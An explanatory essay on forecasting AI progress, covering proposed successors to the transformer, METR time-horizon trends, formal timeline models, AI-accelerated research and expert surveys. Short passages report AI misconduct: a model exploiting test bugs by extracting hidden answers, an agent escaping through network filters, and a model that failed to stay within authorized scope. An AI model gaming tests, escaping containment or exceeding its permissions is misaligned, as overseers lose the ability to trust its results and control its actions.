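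Prediction markets have defined "transformer" in at least two ways that would apply to these designs. Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* counts anything "recognizable as a transformer with modifications", and requires a successor to be as different from transformers as they are from recurrent networks. Its traders put transformers at 97% in December 2025, only weeks before the market was due to close. Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* instead counts a model as a transformer if attention layers do most of the passing of information between tokens, and it includes linear attention.

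| Design | Example | Layers with ordinary attention | A recognizable transformer? | Mostly attention, counting linear attention? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | DeepSeek's recent models | All, on selected tokens | Yes | Yes |
| Hybrid with linear attention | Qwen 3.5 | One in four | Probably | Yes |
| Hybrid with Mamba-2 | Nemotron-H | 8% of the usual number | Debatable | Only if Mamba-2 counts |
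| Linear attention throughout | RWKV's converted Qwen | None | Debatable | Yes |

Under the second definition, a developer could remove every ordinary attention layer and still have a transformer. Nemotron-H, which keeps some of those layers, might not qualify, depending on whether its Mamba-2 layers count as linear attention. The formulas for the two are so close that one well-known paper is titled *Transformers are SSMs* (state-space models). If developers gradually remove attention, a forecast that "the transformer will be replaced by 2035" could therefore come true or fail without any single event that people would call a replacement.

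### Diffusion language models and world models

Some proposed successors change what the network learns to do. A diffusion language model starts with a passage of blanks, predicts many words at once instead of working from left to right, keeps the most probable ones and repeats the process. If it fills in 200 words in 20 rounds, it runs the network 20 times instead of 200, but each run takes more computation because it covers the whole passage.

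The largest published diffusion language model is probably Ant Group's LLaDA 2.0, which came out in late 2025 with 100 billion parameters. Its developers converted it from a model that wrote one token at a time, and reported output about twice as fast as that of similar models. Its network is a transformer. Rush wasn't sure when the host of the CS224U podcast asked him whether diffusion would win him the bet. He said he would have to talk to Frankle about a diffusion model made of transformer blocks.

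Yann LeCun's design for world models, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), predicts a short numerical description of what it hasn't been shown. Given part of a video of a tree, it predicts a description of the missing part and compares it with the description of what really happened. It doesn't try to guess the position of every leaf, which is unpredictable and seldom useful. A robot using V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, could move objects it had not seen before, Transformer reports. V-JEPA 2 has about a billion parameters, far fewer than the largest language models. It too is built from transformer layers, so LeCun could be right about world models without the transformer being replaced.

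Accelerated Understanding, co-founded by the Caltech professor Anima Anandkumar, has a physics model that doesn't use transformers. It uses *neural operators*, which learn how a quantity such as temperature changes through space and time. The company claims the model can take in 5 trillion units of data at once, about 5 million times as much as leading language models, according to 凤凰网科技's *拒绝贝索斯重金邀约后，他们做出一款绕开Transformer的新AI* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. But temperature grids and text aren't comparable inputs, and the model isn't meant for language. It shows that other designs can do well in particular fields while the transformer keeps its lead in language.

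### Who expects a successor, and when

Several prominent researchers expect something beyond today's language models, but few give dates.

| Person | Date | What he expects | Years given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | January 2025 | A new paradigm of AI architectures | 3 to 5 |
| Steven Byrnes | June 2025 | AGI from a brain-like learning algorithm | "Probably 5–25" |
| Ilya Sutskever | November 2025 | AI that learns as people do | 5 to 20 |
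| Sam Altman | By March 2026 | Another architecture after the transformer | None |
| Gary Marcus | March 2022 | Neural networks combined with explicit symbols and rules | None |

In calendar years, LeCun's range is 2028 to 2030, Byrnes's is 2030 to 2050 and Sutskever's is 2030 to 2045. Only LeCun's forecast is for a new architecture, since the other two are for capabilities that might or might not need one.

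They also disagree about what is wrong. LeCun said before leaving Meta in 2025 that "we are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs", and he objects mainly to what such models learn to predict. Sutskever calls 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and thinks the field is now back in an age of research, "just with big computers". He has not said publicly which method he is pursuing. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, argued in his essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* that neural networks need the explicit symbols of older AI. Altman's remark, reported in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, is compatible with language models continuing to improve until the new design arrives.

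Jerry Tworek, who worked on reasoning models at OpenAI, used to believe that large-scale reinforcement learning was the last thing needed to reach AGI. According to 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), he now thinks that it has not led to AGI, and he has left OpenAI to work on a next-generation architecture. His change of mind deserves some weight because he helped develop the method he now finds insufficient.

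Most of these people have a stake in the answer. LeCun, Sutskever and Tworek have left large companies for start-ups that need investors to believe in a successor to the transformer. Altman's company earns its money from transformers, so his expectation of a new architecture is slightly more informative than theirs, though it doesn't commit him to anything.

Frankle is the clearest sceptic of an imminent replacement. In a podcast interview that TubeGraph summarizes, he calls it "ahistorical" to expect something to suddenly far surpass the transformer. He thinks good architectures take roughly a generation to find, and that science makes big leaps and then consolidates for a while. He also concedes that LSTMs might have gone much further if the field had put the same effort into scaling them. This weakens his argument slightly, since it suggests that a successor might already exist and lack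 only that effort.

Manifold's traders held both positions. They gave a transformer only a 51% chance of being the first AGI, even counting linear-attention models as transformers. This is consistent with betting heavily on Frankle, because his wager ends in January 2027 and the AGI market could run until 2049.

### Why laboratories stay with the transformer

TheSequence's *Transformers or Not?* (2026) says the transformer holds its position because it has "the best scaling story". It improves fairly predictably as developers add data, parameters and compute, and that predictability is valuable to a company about to spend a billion dollars on a training run.

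Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new design would halve the cost of three $1 billion training runs, saving $1.5 billion, but that a failed first run would waste $1 billion. If the chance of success is 30%, the expected gain from switching is 0.3 × 1.5 − 0.7 × 1 = −$0.25 billion, so the developer should stay with the transformer. If smaller tests raise the chance to 60%, the expected gain is 0.6 × 1.5 − 0.4 × 1 = +$0.5 billion, and the developer should switch. Hybrids do well under this reasoning because a developer can replace a few layers at a time and stop when quality drops.

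The research behind such choices has also narrowed. The OECD's *Is there a narrowing of AI research?* summarizes a 2020 study in which Klinger and colleagues analysed the abstracts of about 100,000 AI papers. The variety of topics grew from the late 2000s, levelled off in the mid-2010s and then began to fall, even as the number of papers rose steeply. Companies worked on a narrower range of topics than universities, and their papers received more citations. Elite universities such as MIT and Stanford resembled the companies.

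The study ends in 2020, before the boom in language models, and it measures topics across all of AI rather than competing network designs. Klinger and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the narrowing was harmful, since researchers may have stopped wasting effort on dead ends. Still, incentives probably lead the field to explore too little. A researcher who improves the transformer by 2% can publish this year and find a job, while one who spends five years on an alternative takes most of the risk and, if it works, captures little of the benefit.

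Recent events only partly support Scott Alexander's claim, in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, that leading laboratories won't risk a new paradigm while scaling still works. Alibaba and Ant Group put hybrids into their largest models while scaling was still working, because long inputs cost too much. Google DeepMind announced in early 2025 that it would build large world models alongside its language models. Laboratories seem unwilling to base their main product on a completely different design, but they will change much of the existing one to save money. Chinese companies have had more reason to do so because they have had less access to the best chips.

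### Could they switch within months?

Alexander predicts that if scaling stopped working, there would be "a few months of confusion" while the laboratories tried the many proposals they already have, and then progress would resume from wherever language models left off. On this view, even someone who thinks language models will fail should extrapolate from their progress, because the interruption would be short.

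The spread of state-space and linear designs shows how fast developers could switch to a new architecture. The first Mamba paper came out in December 2023, and 26 months later Ling 2.5 used a related kind of layer at a trillion parameters, even though no crisis had forced developers to hurry. Developers have also learned to convert trained transformers to other designs, as RWKV did with Qwen, which saves most of the cost of training from scratch. With ten times the money and an emergency, a similar change might well take only months.

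However, those designs were easy to adopt because they use the same text, training objective and chips as transformers. A system that learns continually from its own experience might not need the text-prediction stage that produces today's models, so its developers could not convert an existing model. They would have to build environments for it to act in, find ways to tell whether it was learning the right things, and perhaps order different hardware, in which case the hardware lottery could count against them. If the system learns partly through robots, it can gather that experience only as fast as the robots can move, except in simulation.

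The right proposal may also be hard to recognize. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute (a factor of 10^0.35). If a successor's advantage over the transformer grew at the same rate, and it only matched the transformer in a test at one ten-thousandth of full scale, it would be about 25 times as efficient at full scale, four tenfold increases later. A laboratory comparing dozens of candidates in small tests could easily discard it. MiniMax had the opposite experience, with a design that looked fine in small tests and disappointed in large ones. Measuring how each candidate improves with scale would help with both problems, but it takes many more training runs.

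The transformer's successor may not be among the existing proposals. The transformer came twenty years after the LSTM, even though researchers published many other designs in between. The field is now far larger and has far more compute, so another twenty-year search seems unlikely, but a search of several years would not be surprising.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a workable successor already exists and laboratories could adopt it in six months, and a 50% chance that finding and developing one would take ten years. The average delay is then 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.25 years. A forecaster who gives Alexander a 50% chance of being right about the months of confusion should therefore still allow for a long interruption when extending the trend in language models past the point where they stop improving.

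## What do trends and formal models say about the coming generations?

A trend forecaster can estimate when AI will reach a given level of performance without knowing what will replace the transformer. The forecaster measures how well the best system performs each year, whatever its design, fits a curve to the results and extends the curve to that level.

In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander uses airspeed records as an example of a trend that continued across successive technologies. The record rose through three or four types of engine, from propellers to turbojets to ramjets. Each type improved quickly, slowed near its limits and gave way to the next. Somebody extending the trend in the propeller age could have predicted the dates of later records fairly accurately without having heard of a turbojet. But the record then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an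 hour, because nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor to the ramjet. A forecaster can extend a trend without knowing the next design, but only by assuming that somebody will develop it in time.

As far as outsiders know, every record-setting model on the two best-known AI trend lines is a transformer. The lines span several changes of training method, so they give some evidence about what happens when training methods change, but none about what happens during a shift in architecture.

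### Time horizons and the capabilities index

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures an AI system's *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the system completes at a stated success rate. METR pays programmers to attempt software tasks, times them, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI system then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

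P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, since the success rate is one half when t = h.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are self-contained, with clear criteria for success, and that the people timed were new to the problem, like freelance contractors. A system with a two-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do everything a person does in two hours. Its chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

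GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a horizon of about 4 minutes, and METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. That is a 180-fold increase in 35 months, or one doubling every 4.7 months. METR's original study found a doubling every seven months since 2019. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Part of this drop came from the change of tasks, which raised GPT-5's measured horizon by 55% and lowered those of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%.

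Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has no natural unit, so its trend is measured in points per year rather than doublings. The top score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's page on Astra. That is about 16 points a year, close to the 14 a year that Epoch AI has measured since reasoning models appeared, so progress in 2026 was fairly ordinary, judging by public models alone.

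### One extrapolation at two speeds

A forecaster can extend the time-horizon trend by counting the doublings between today's horizon and a target, then multiplying by the doubling time. The table starts from a 12-hour horizon in February 2026 and compares doubling times of four and seven months.

| Target horizon | Doublings needed | At 4 months each | At 7 months each | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
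| One working month (167 hours) | 3.8 | May 2027 | April 2028 | 11 months |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | July 2028 | May 2030 | 22 months |
| 100 working years | 14.0 | October 2030 | April 2034 | 42 months |

The two forecasts move apart by three months with every doubling. That gap is manageable for a company planning for 2027, but over twenty years both trends produce absurd numbers. By February 2046, the four-month trend gives a horizon of about seven quadrillion working years, over a thousand times as much work as everybody who has ever lived could have done. The seven-month trend gives 126 million working years. Neither figure is usable as a forecast, because "length of task" stops having a meaning long before then.

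### A ruler that is too short

By early 2026, METR's task set could no longer measure the best systems well. It has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. METR (2026) called it nearly saturated in February. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Near the end of the range, the result depends on a few tasks. In a March note, METR (2026) recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon without the public tasks, and the estimate fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from a handful of public optimization problems on which Opus 4.6 did very well.

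Surprisingly, failures on easy tasks can raise a model's estimated time horizon. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as if it had passed every task under 15 minutes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9. The same curve has to fit both short and long tasks, so failures on easy tasks flatten it and push the point where it crosses 50% further out.

Human completion times are another source of error. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and it has probably overestimated the lengths of the longest tasks the most.

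The problem became severe when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Sol exploited bugs in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting these attempts as failures gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, discarding them gave 71, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR considered none of these estimates robust. Going from 11.3 to 270 hours takes about 4.6 doublings, so the scoring rule alone could move the dates in the table by 18 months at the faster rate or 32 at the slower.

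The same proportional increase in time horizon can also represent a large or a small improvement. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates how difficult each task is for AI and compares this with the time it takes a human. Tasks of 2 to 30 minutes turn out to be about equally hard for AI, whereas outside that range difficulty rises steadily with human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they see no reason why difficulty should keep rising at the same rate beyond 30 hours, the range that every extrapolation now has to cover.

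METR published a new set of measurements in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. AI systems performed worse on work that needed judgement. When METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

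### Is the curve about to flatten?

No exponential continues for ever, and the early part of an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, looks just like one. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, published in February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that growth in AI capabilities might already be slowing. They fitted a sigmoid to METR's time horizons for 15 leading systems, the latest from November 2025, and put the inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow, at 6 June 2025.

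A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the curve's inflection date, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the task set of the time, so if the curve passed close to GPT-5, its ceiling was at most about four and a half hours. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% on the new tasks, and raising the ceiling by the same proportion gives about seven hours. Opus 4.6 then scored 12 hours. Alexander ranks the Wharton curve first in a "Hall Of Fame" of forecasts that predicted flattening too early, ahead of yearly predictions that the growth of solar power was about to level off.

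Part of the problem was that the researchers fitted the curve by minimizing the squared error in the horizon itself, while METR works with its logarithm. A 25% error is one minute for GPT-4 but 34 minutes for GPT-5, and once squared, the GPT-5 error counts more than a thousand times as much. The fit therefore depended almost entirely on the last few systems. METR also objects more generally that when only the left side of a sigmoid is visible, small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings.

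Alexander's example is weaker evidence against the paper's other model, in which Ge and colleagues multiply two sigmoids, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning training. The first reached its inflection point in November 2024, and the second was due to reach its own in June 2026. This model stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so a high score in February could not refute it. METR's November results count against it, but only a few months of data are relevant.

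The researchers also proved that a product of sigmoids, each starting as the last one flattens, keeps growing rapidly until the final one levels off. On this account, the trend will last as long as researchers keep finding methods as useful as reasoning training. The fitted curve gives no information about how quickly new methods will arrive.

When nobody understands the process behind a trend, Alexander falls back on Lindy's law to estimate how long it will last. He dates the current trend from 2019, so it was seven years old in 2026, and its chance of ending within two years is 2/(7 + 2), or 22%. That is a good answer to someone who is sure that progress will stop next year. But the same formula puts the chance of the trend ending by 2046 at 20/(7 + 20), or 74%.

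### Money, power and chips

Forecasters can estimate some limits on growth without guessing at new ideas. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), by researchers at Epoch AI, calculates that developers could train a model with about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, roughly 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. Electricity was the tightest constraint, followed by the supply of chips. The estimate is of what would be possible if companies chose to pay for it.

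Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend about $725 billion on data centres and other capital investment in 2026, up 77% in a year, according to Tom's Hardware. If that growth continued, they would spend about $7 trillion in 2030, more than a fifth of current annual US GDP. Some of this spending is unrelated to AI, and AI revenue may grow fast enough to fund more investment than seems plausible today. Still, growth of 77% a year is very unlikely to last into the 2030s, and in a model where progress follows compute, progress should slow when that growth ends.

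Toby Ord expects the slowdown earlier, and in a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum he predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He argues in essays such as *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that reinforcement learning was cheap to expand only because developers started with so little of it. For example, if a model's ordinary training cost $100 million and its reinforcement learning cost $100,000, multiplying the reinforcement learning by a thousand would only double the total cost, to $200 million. The next tenfold increase would raise it to $1.1 billion. Reinforcement learning also yields little information per hour on long tasks, because a system may work for hours and get a single pass or fail at the end.

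Ord's argument explains well why progress sped up after 2024, and it implies that the extra speed was temporary. It doesn't rule out a new training method whose early gains also take little compute.

### Biological anchors

A formal model replaces the single trend with separate assumptions about its causes. The best-known early example is *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy. TAI stands for *transformative AI*, meaning AI whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution.

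Cotra first estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system with 2020 algorithms, using biology to set the range. A human brain may do the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, and thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so learning from birth to adulthood takes roughly 10²⁴ FLOP. Repeating all the computation nervous systems did during evolution might take 10⁴¹ FLOP. She put about two-thirds of her weight on estimates in between, which are based on how much experience a neural network about as powerful as a brain would need.

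She then estimated when somebody could afford it. She assumed, in round numbers, that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that spending would double every two years up to a limit. She also assumed that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, that this amount would double every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the computation required about every two and a half years.

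Suppose the requirement is 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. In 2025, $1 billion buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which algorithmic progress since 2020 makes equivalent to about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The shortfall is 22.6 doublings. The three trends together provide 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.3 doublings a year, so the requirement becomes affordable after about 17 years, in 2042. If algorithms instead halve the requirement every nine months, the rate Erdil and Besiroglu measured for image recognition, it becomes affordable in 2033.

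Cotra's median was about 2050 in 2020 and about 2040 in 2022. In early 2026, by then at METR, she revised a set of predictions a month after making them because she had underestimated software agents, according to AI Productivity's *AI Forecaster Ajeya Cotra Says Agent Capabilities Are Doubling Every 3.5 Months*.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, objected in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that AI will use compute so differently from a brain that the brain's consumption can't be used to predict when AI will arrive. This is a good objection to the anchors themselves, which span 17 powers of ten. The second half of the calculation has held up better as a method, because Cotra had to state how fast she thought algorithms were improving, so anyone with a better measurement could put it in and get a new date.

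### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, released a new forecasting model in December 2025. It includes a feedback loop in which AI systems help to produce better algorithms, which in turn lead to better AI systems, whereas Cotra treated algorithmic improvement as a steady trend.

1. The forecaster enters expected growth in compute and research staff.
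2. AI systems add to the human programmers' work. The model combines this labour with the compute available for experiments, and more of one helps less and less if the other stays fixed.
3. It multiplies the result by "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running.
4. The research produces better algorithms, although each improvement is harder to find than the last. Better algorithms multiplied by training compute give the *effective compute* of the next system.
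5. Effective compute determines that system's time horizon, how much programming it can automate and how good its taste is, and these feed back into steps 2 and 3.

Its first major milestone is an *automated coder*, an AI that could replace all the programmers in an AI company. It arrives when the time horizon passes a threshold set by the forecaster. In their April 2026 update, which assumed that horizons were doubling about every four months, Kokotajlo moved his median for this event from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* shows that during 2025 both men moved their dates for broader automation later, and that rapid progress at Anthropic then led them to move those dates earlier again.

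Two people using the same equations therefore disagreed by two years about an event that was two to four years away. The forecast depends heavily on inputs that nobody can measure, such as the time horizon an automated coder would need and the value of research taste. The model's estimate of AI progress so far also relies on METR's time horizons, so it shares the problems of a task set with no tasks longer than 30 hours.

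### When AI does the research

Short and long forecasts differ most in what they assume about the feedback loop in this model. Suppose a laboratory takes a year to double the efficiency of its AI software. The better AI speeds up the research, but the next doubling is harder because researchers have already used the easier ideas. If the two effects cancel out, ten doublings take ten years. If the speed-up is somewhat stronger, so that each doubling takes 80% as long as the one before, ten doublings take four and a half years. If the added difficulty is stronger, so that each doubling takes 25% longer than the one before, they take 33 years.

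A modest difference in the estimate of one ratio therefore changes the time needed for the same thousandfold improvement from five years to a human generation. A forecaster who expects strong feedback has little need to ask what will succeed the transformer, because automated researchers would look for it.

The best evidence on this comes from Anthropic, which gave METR access to internal data and staff for 11 weeks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI. Staff using the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

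Self-reports of this kind are unreliable. In a trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools while believing that the tools had made them 20% faster. Even if the figure of 12 were accurate, overall progress could speed up much less. If half the time on a research project goes to work that AI does 12 times as fast, and the other half to waiting for experiments to run, the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast. An AI that did its half instantly would only double the project's speed. METR saw no evidence of serious bottlenecks that would prevent more acceleration, which would be the most important finding in the assessment if outsiders could check it.

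Outside readers mostly can't check the evidence on how much AI research and development has sped up at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, but let METR publish its main conclusions about risk. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to verify, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap.

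Anthropic's own public estimate had been lower. In the public version of an August document, it wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is small, and it matters mainly because Anthropic had attached importance to the round number.

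The acceleration shows up mainly in models that the public has not seen. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, TheZvi concedes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once and otherwise kept its usual pace. He notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors without human help. METR found nothing like that at Anthropic, where people still direct the work. One year of progress at twice the usual rate is also too short a record to show whether each doubling will be quicker than the last.

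OpenAI's measurements support a slower forecast. Its automated research intern often needed human help with tasks of a few hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compares OpenAI's data on real internal work with *AI 2027* and an extension of METR's chart. The length of task that OpenAI's AI could handle at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than either implied. He thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks because a computer has to be able to mark them.

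METR's results on judgement support the same conclusion, and Naam is right to want data from real work. His comparison has a weakness, however, because employees give AI harder jobs as it improves. Its success rate at work could therefore stay level while its abilities rise. To measure ability separately from job difficulty, OpenAI would have to test old and new systems on the same sample of real tasks.

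Some forecasters have nevertheless extended the trend to research. AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, according to some tentative extrapolations in a paper by more than 20 researchers that Exame reported on in September. This forecast is close to the four-month column of the table above and has the same uncertainties.

### Deliberate delay

All these calculations assume that developers will go as fast as they can, which some did not do in 2026. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it announced a much wider pause after an agent escaped through network filters. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.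 A forecast based only on technical trends would have missed the release date because OpenAI chose to hold the model back, and none of the formal models above includes such decisions.

Forecasters need to specify whether they are dating a system's training or its release, because a laboratory can widen the gap between the two by deliberately delaying release. On 12 September, Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down. Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October, the last of them in September or October, and those models were behind much of the acceleration that METR measured.

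Company rules could delay development in response to measurements like METR's. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed low catastrophic risks, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research. A threshold slows development only if crossing it requires someone to stop, and if the company and its reviewers agree on when it has been crossed.

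A lasting slowdown would matter far more than a two-week pause. In the table, a four-month doubling time gives a horizon of one working year in July 2028. If an agreement between laboratories or governments lengthened the doubling time to eight months from January 2027, that date would move 19 months to February 2030. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it. A forecaster who gave such an agreement a 30% chance would put the average delay at about six months, although the actual delay would be either zero or 19 months.

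## Why do expert estimates run from two years to fifty?

A formal model calculates a date from its inputs, while a survey asks people for one. The answers range from "already here" to the end of the century, and a good part of that range comes from differences in the questions rather than disagreement about AI.

### Four rounds of one survey

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the October 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. One question was about *high-level machine intelligence*, which exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues told respondents to judge what would be feasible, not what companies would adopt, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The combined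 forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

Another question was about *full automation of labour*, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The forecast was a 10% chance of reaching this point by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

AI Impacts ran its latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The new dates in the table come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio. The sample sizes come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the older dates come from *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a post on LessWrong. Each date is the year in which the combined forecast reaches 50%.

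| Asked in | Respondents | Better at every task | Better at every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts published the latest answers 21 months after collecting them. The respondents could have tried OpenAI's first reasoning model, but none of the systems released in 2025 or 2026, so their estimate of 2042 is already fairly old.

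It is also not a typical respondent's date. In 2023 each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves and found the year in which the average passed 50%. Suppose five people put the chance of high-level machine intelligence by some year at 95%, 80%, 40%, 20% and 15%. The average is 50%, but the middle respondent gave 40%. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls.

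### A panel, a forecasting site and a small poll

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the April and May 2026 round. Under its demanding definition of AGI, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

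The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

Anyone can enter a forecast on Metaculus. The site's question list of 26 July 2026 gave August 2028 for "weakly general AI", from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", from about 1,900. The weak version requires one system to pass a fairly easy Turing test, score well on a language test and on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and explore all of an old Atari game. For the stronger version, a system must pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who try to expose the machine, score highly on academic and programming questions, and be able to assemble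 a model car with a robot.

The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. The median respondent is therefore just inside the three-to-five-year group. Cybernews's definition of AGI requires much less than LEAP does. It covers any system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained for.

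### What the question describes

Taken literally, the two AI Impacts forecasts are inconsistent. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that do every task better than people can also do every occupation better. Full automation of labour should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence, but in all four rounds its forecast date was at least 56 years later.

Differences of opinion between the respondents are unlikely to explain the gap between the answers about tasks and those about occupations. Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, and 1,714 people answered the one about tasks while 774 answered the one about occupations. Random groups of this size should hold much the same views.

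Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue undisturbed. The people asked about occupations first had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking through particular jobs may have made total automation seem further off. Some respondents may also have imagined robots when they read "occupations" and software when they read "tasks", or estimated when the machines would be adopted, despite instructions not to.

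Adoption alone would probably not account for 69 years. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives an even chance that less than ten years will pass between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of all knowledge work.

The gap also looks larger in years than in probability. The 2023 forecast for tasks rises from 10% to 50% between 2027 and 2047, or two percentage points a year. The forecast for occupations rises by the same amount between 2037 and 2116, or about half a point a year. If news raised everyone's estimates by five percentage points, the 50% date would move about two and a half years earlier for tasks and about ten years earlier for occupations. This is probably one reason the occupation dates are so unstable. They moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in 2023.

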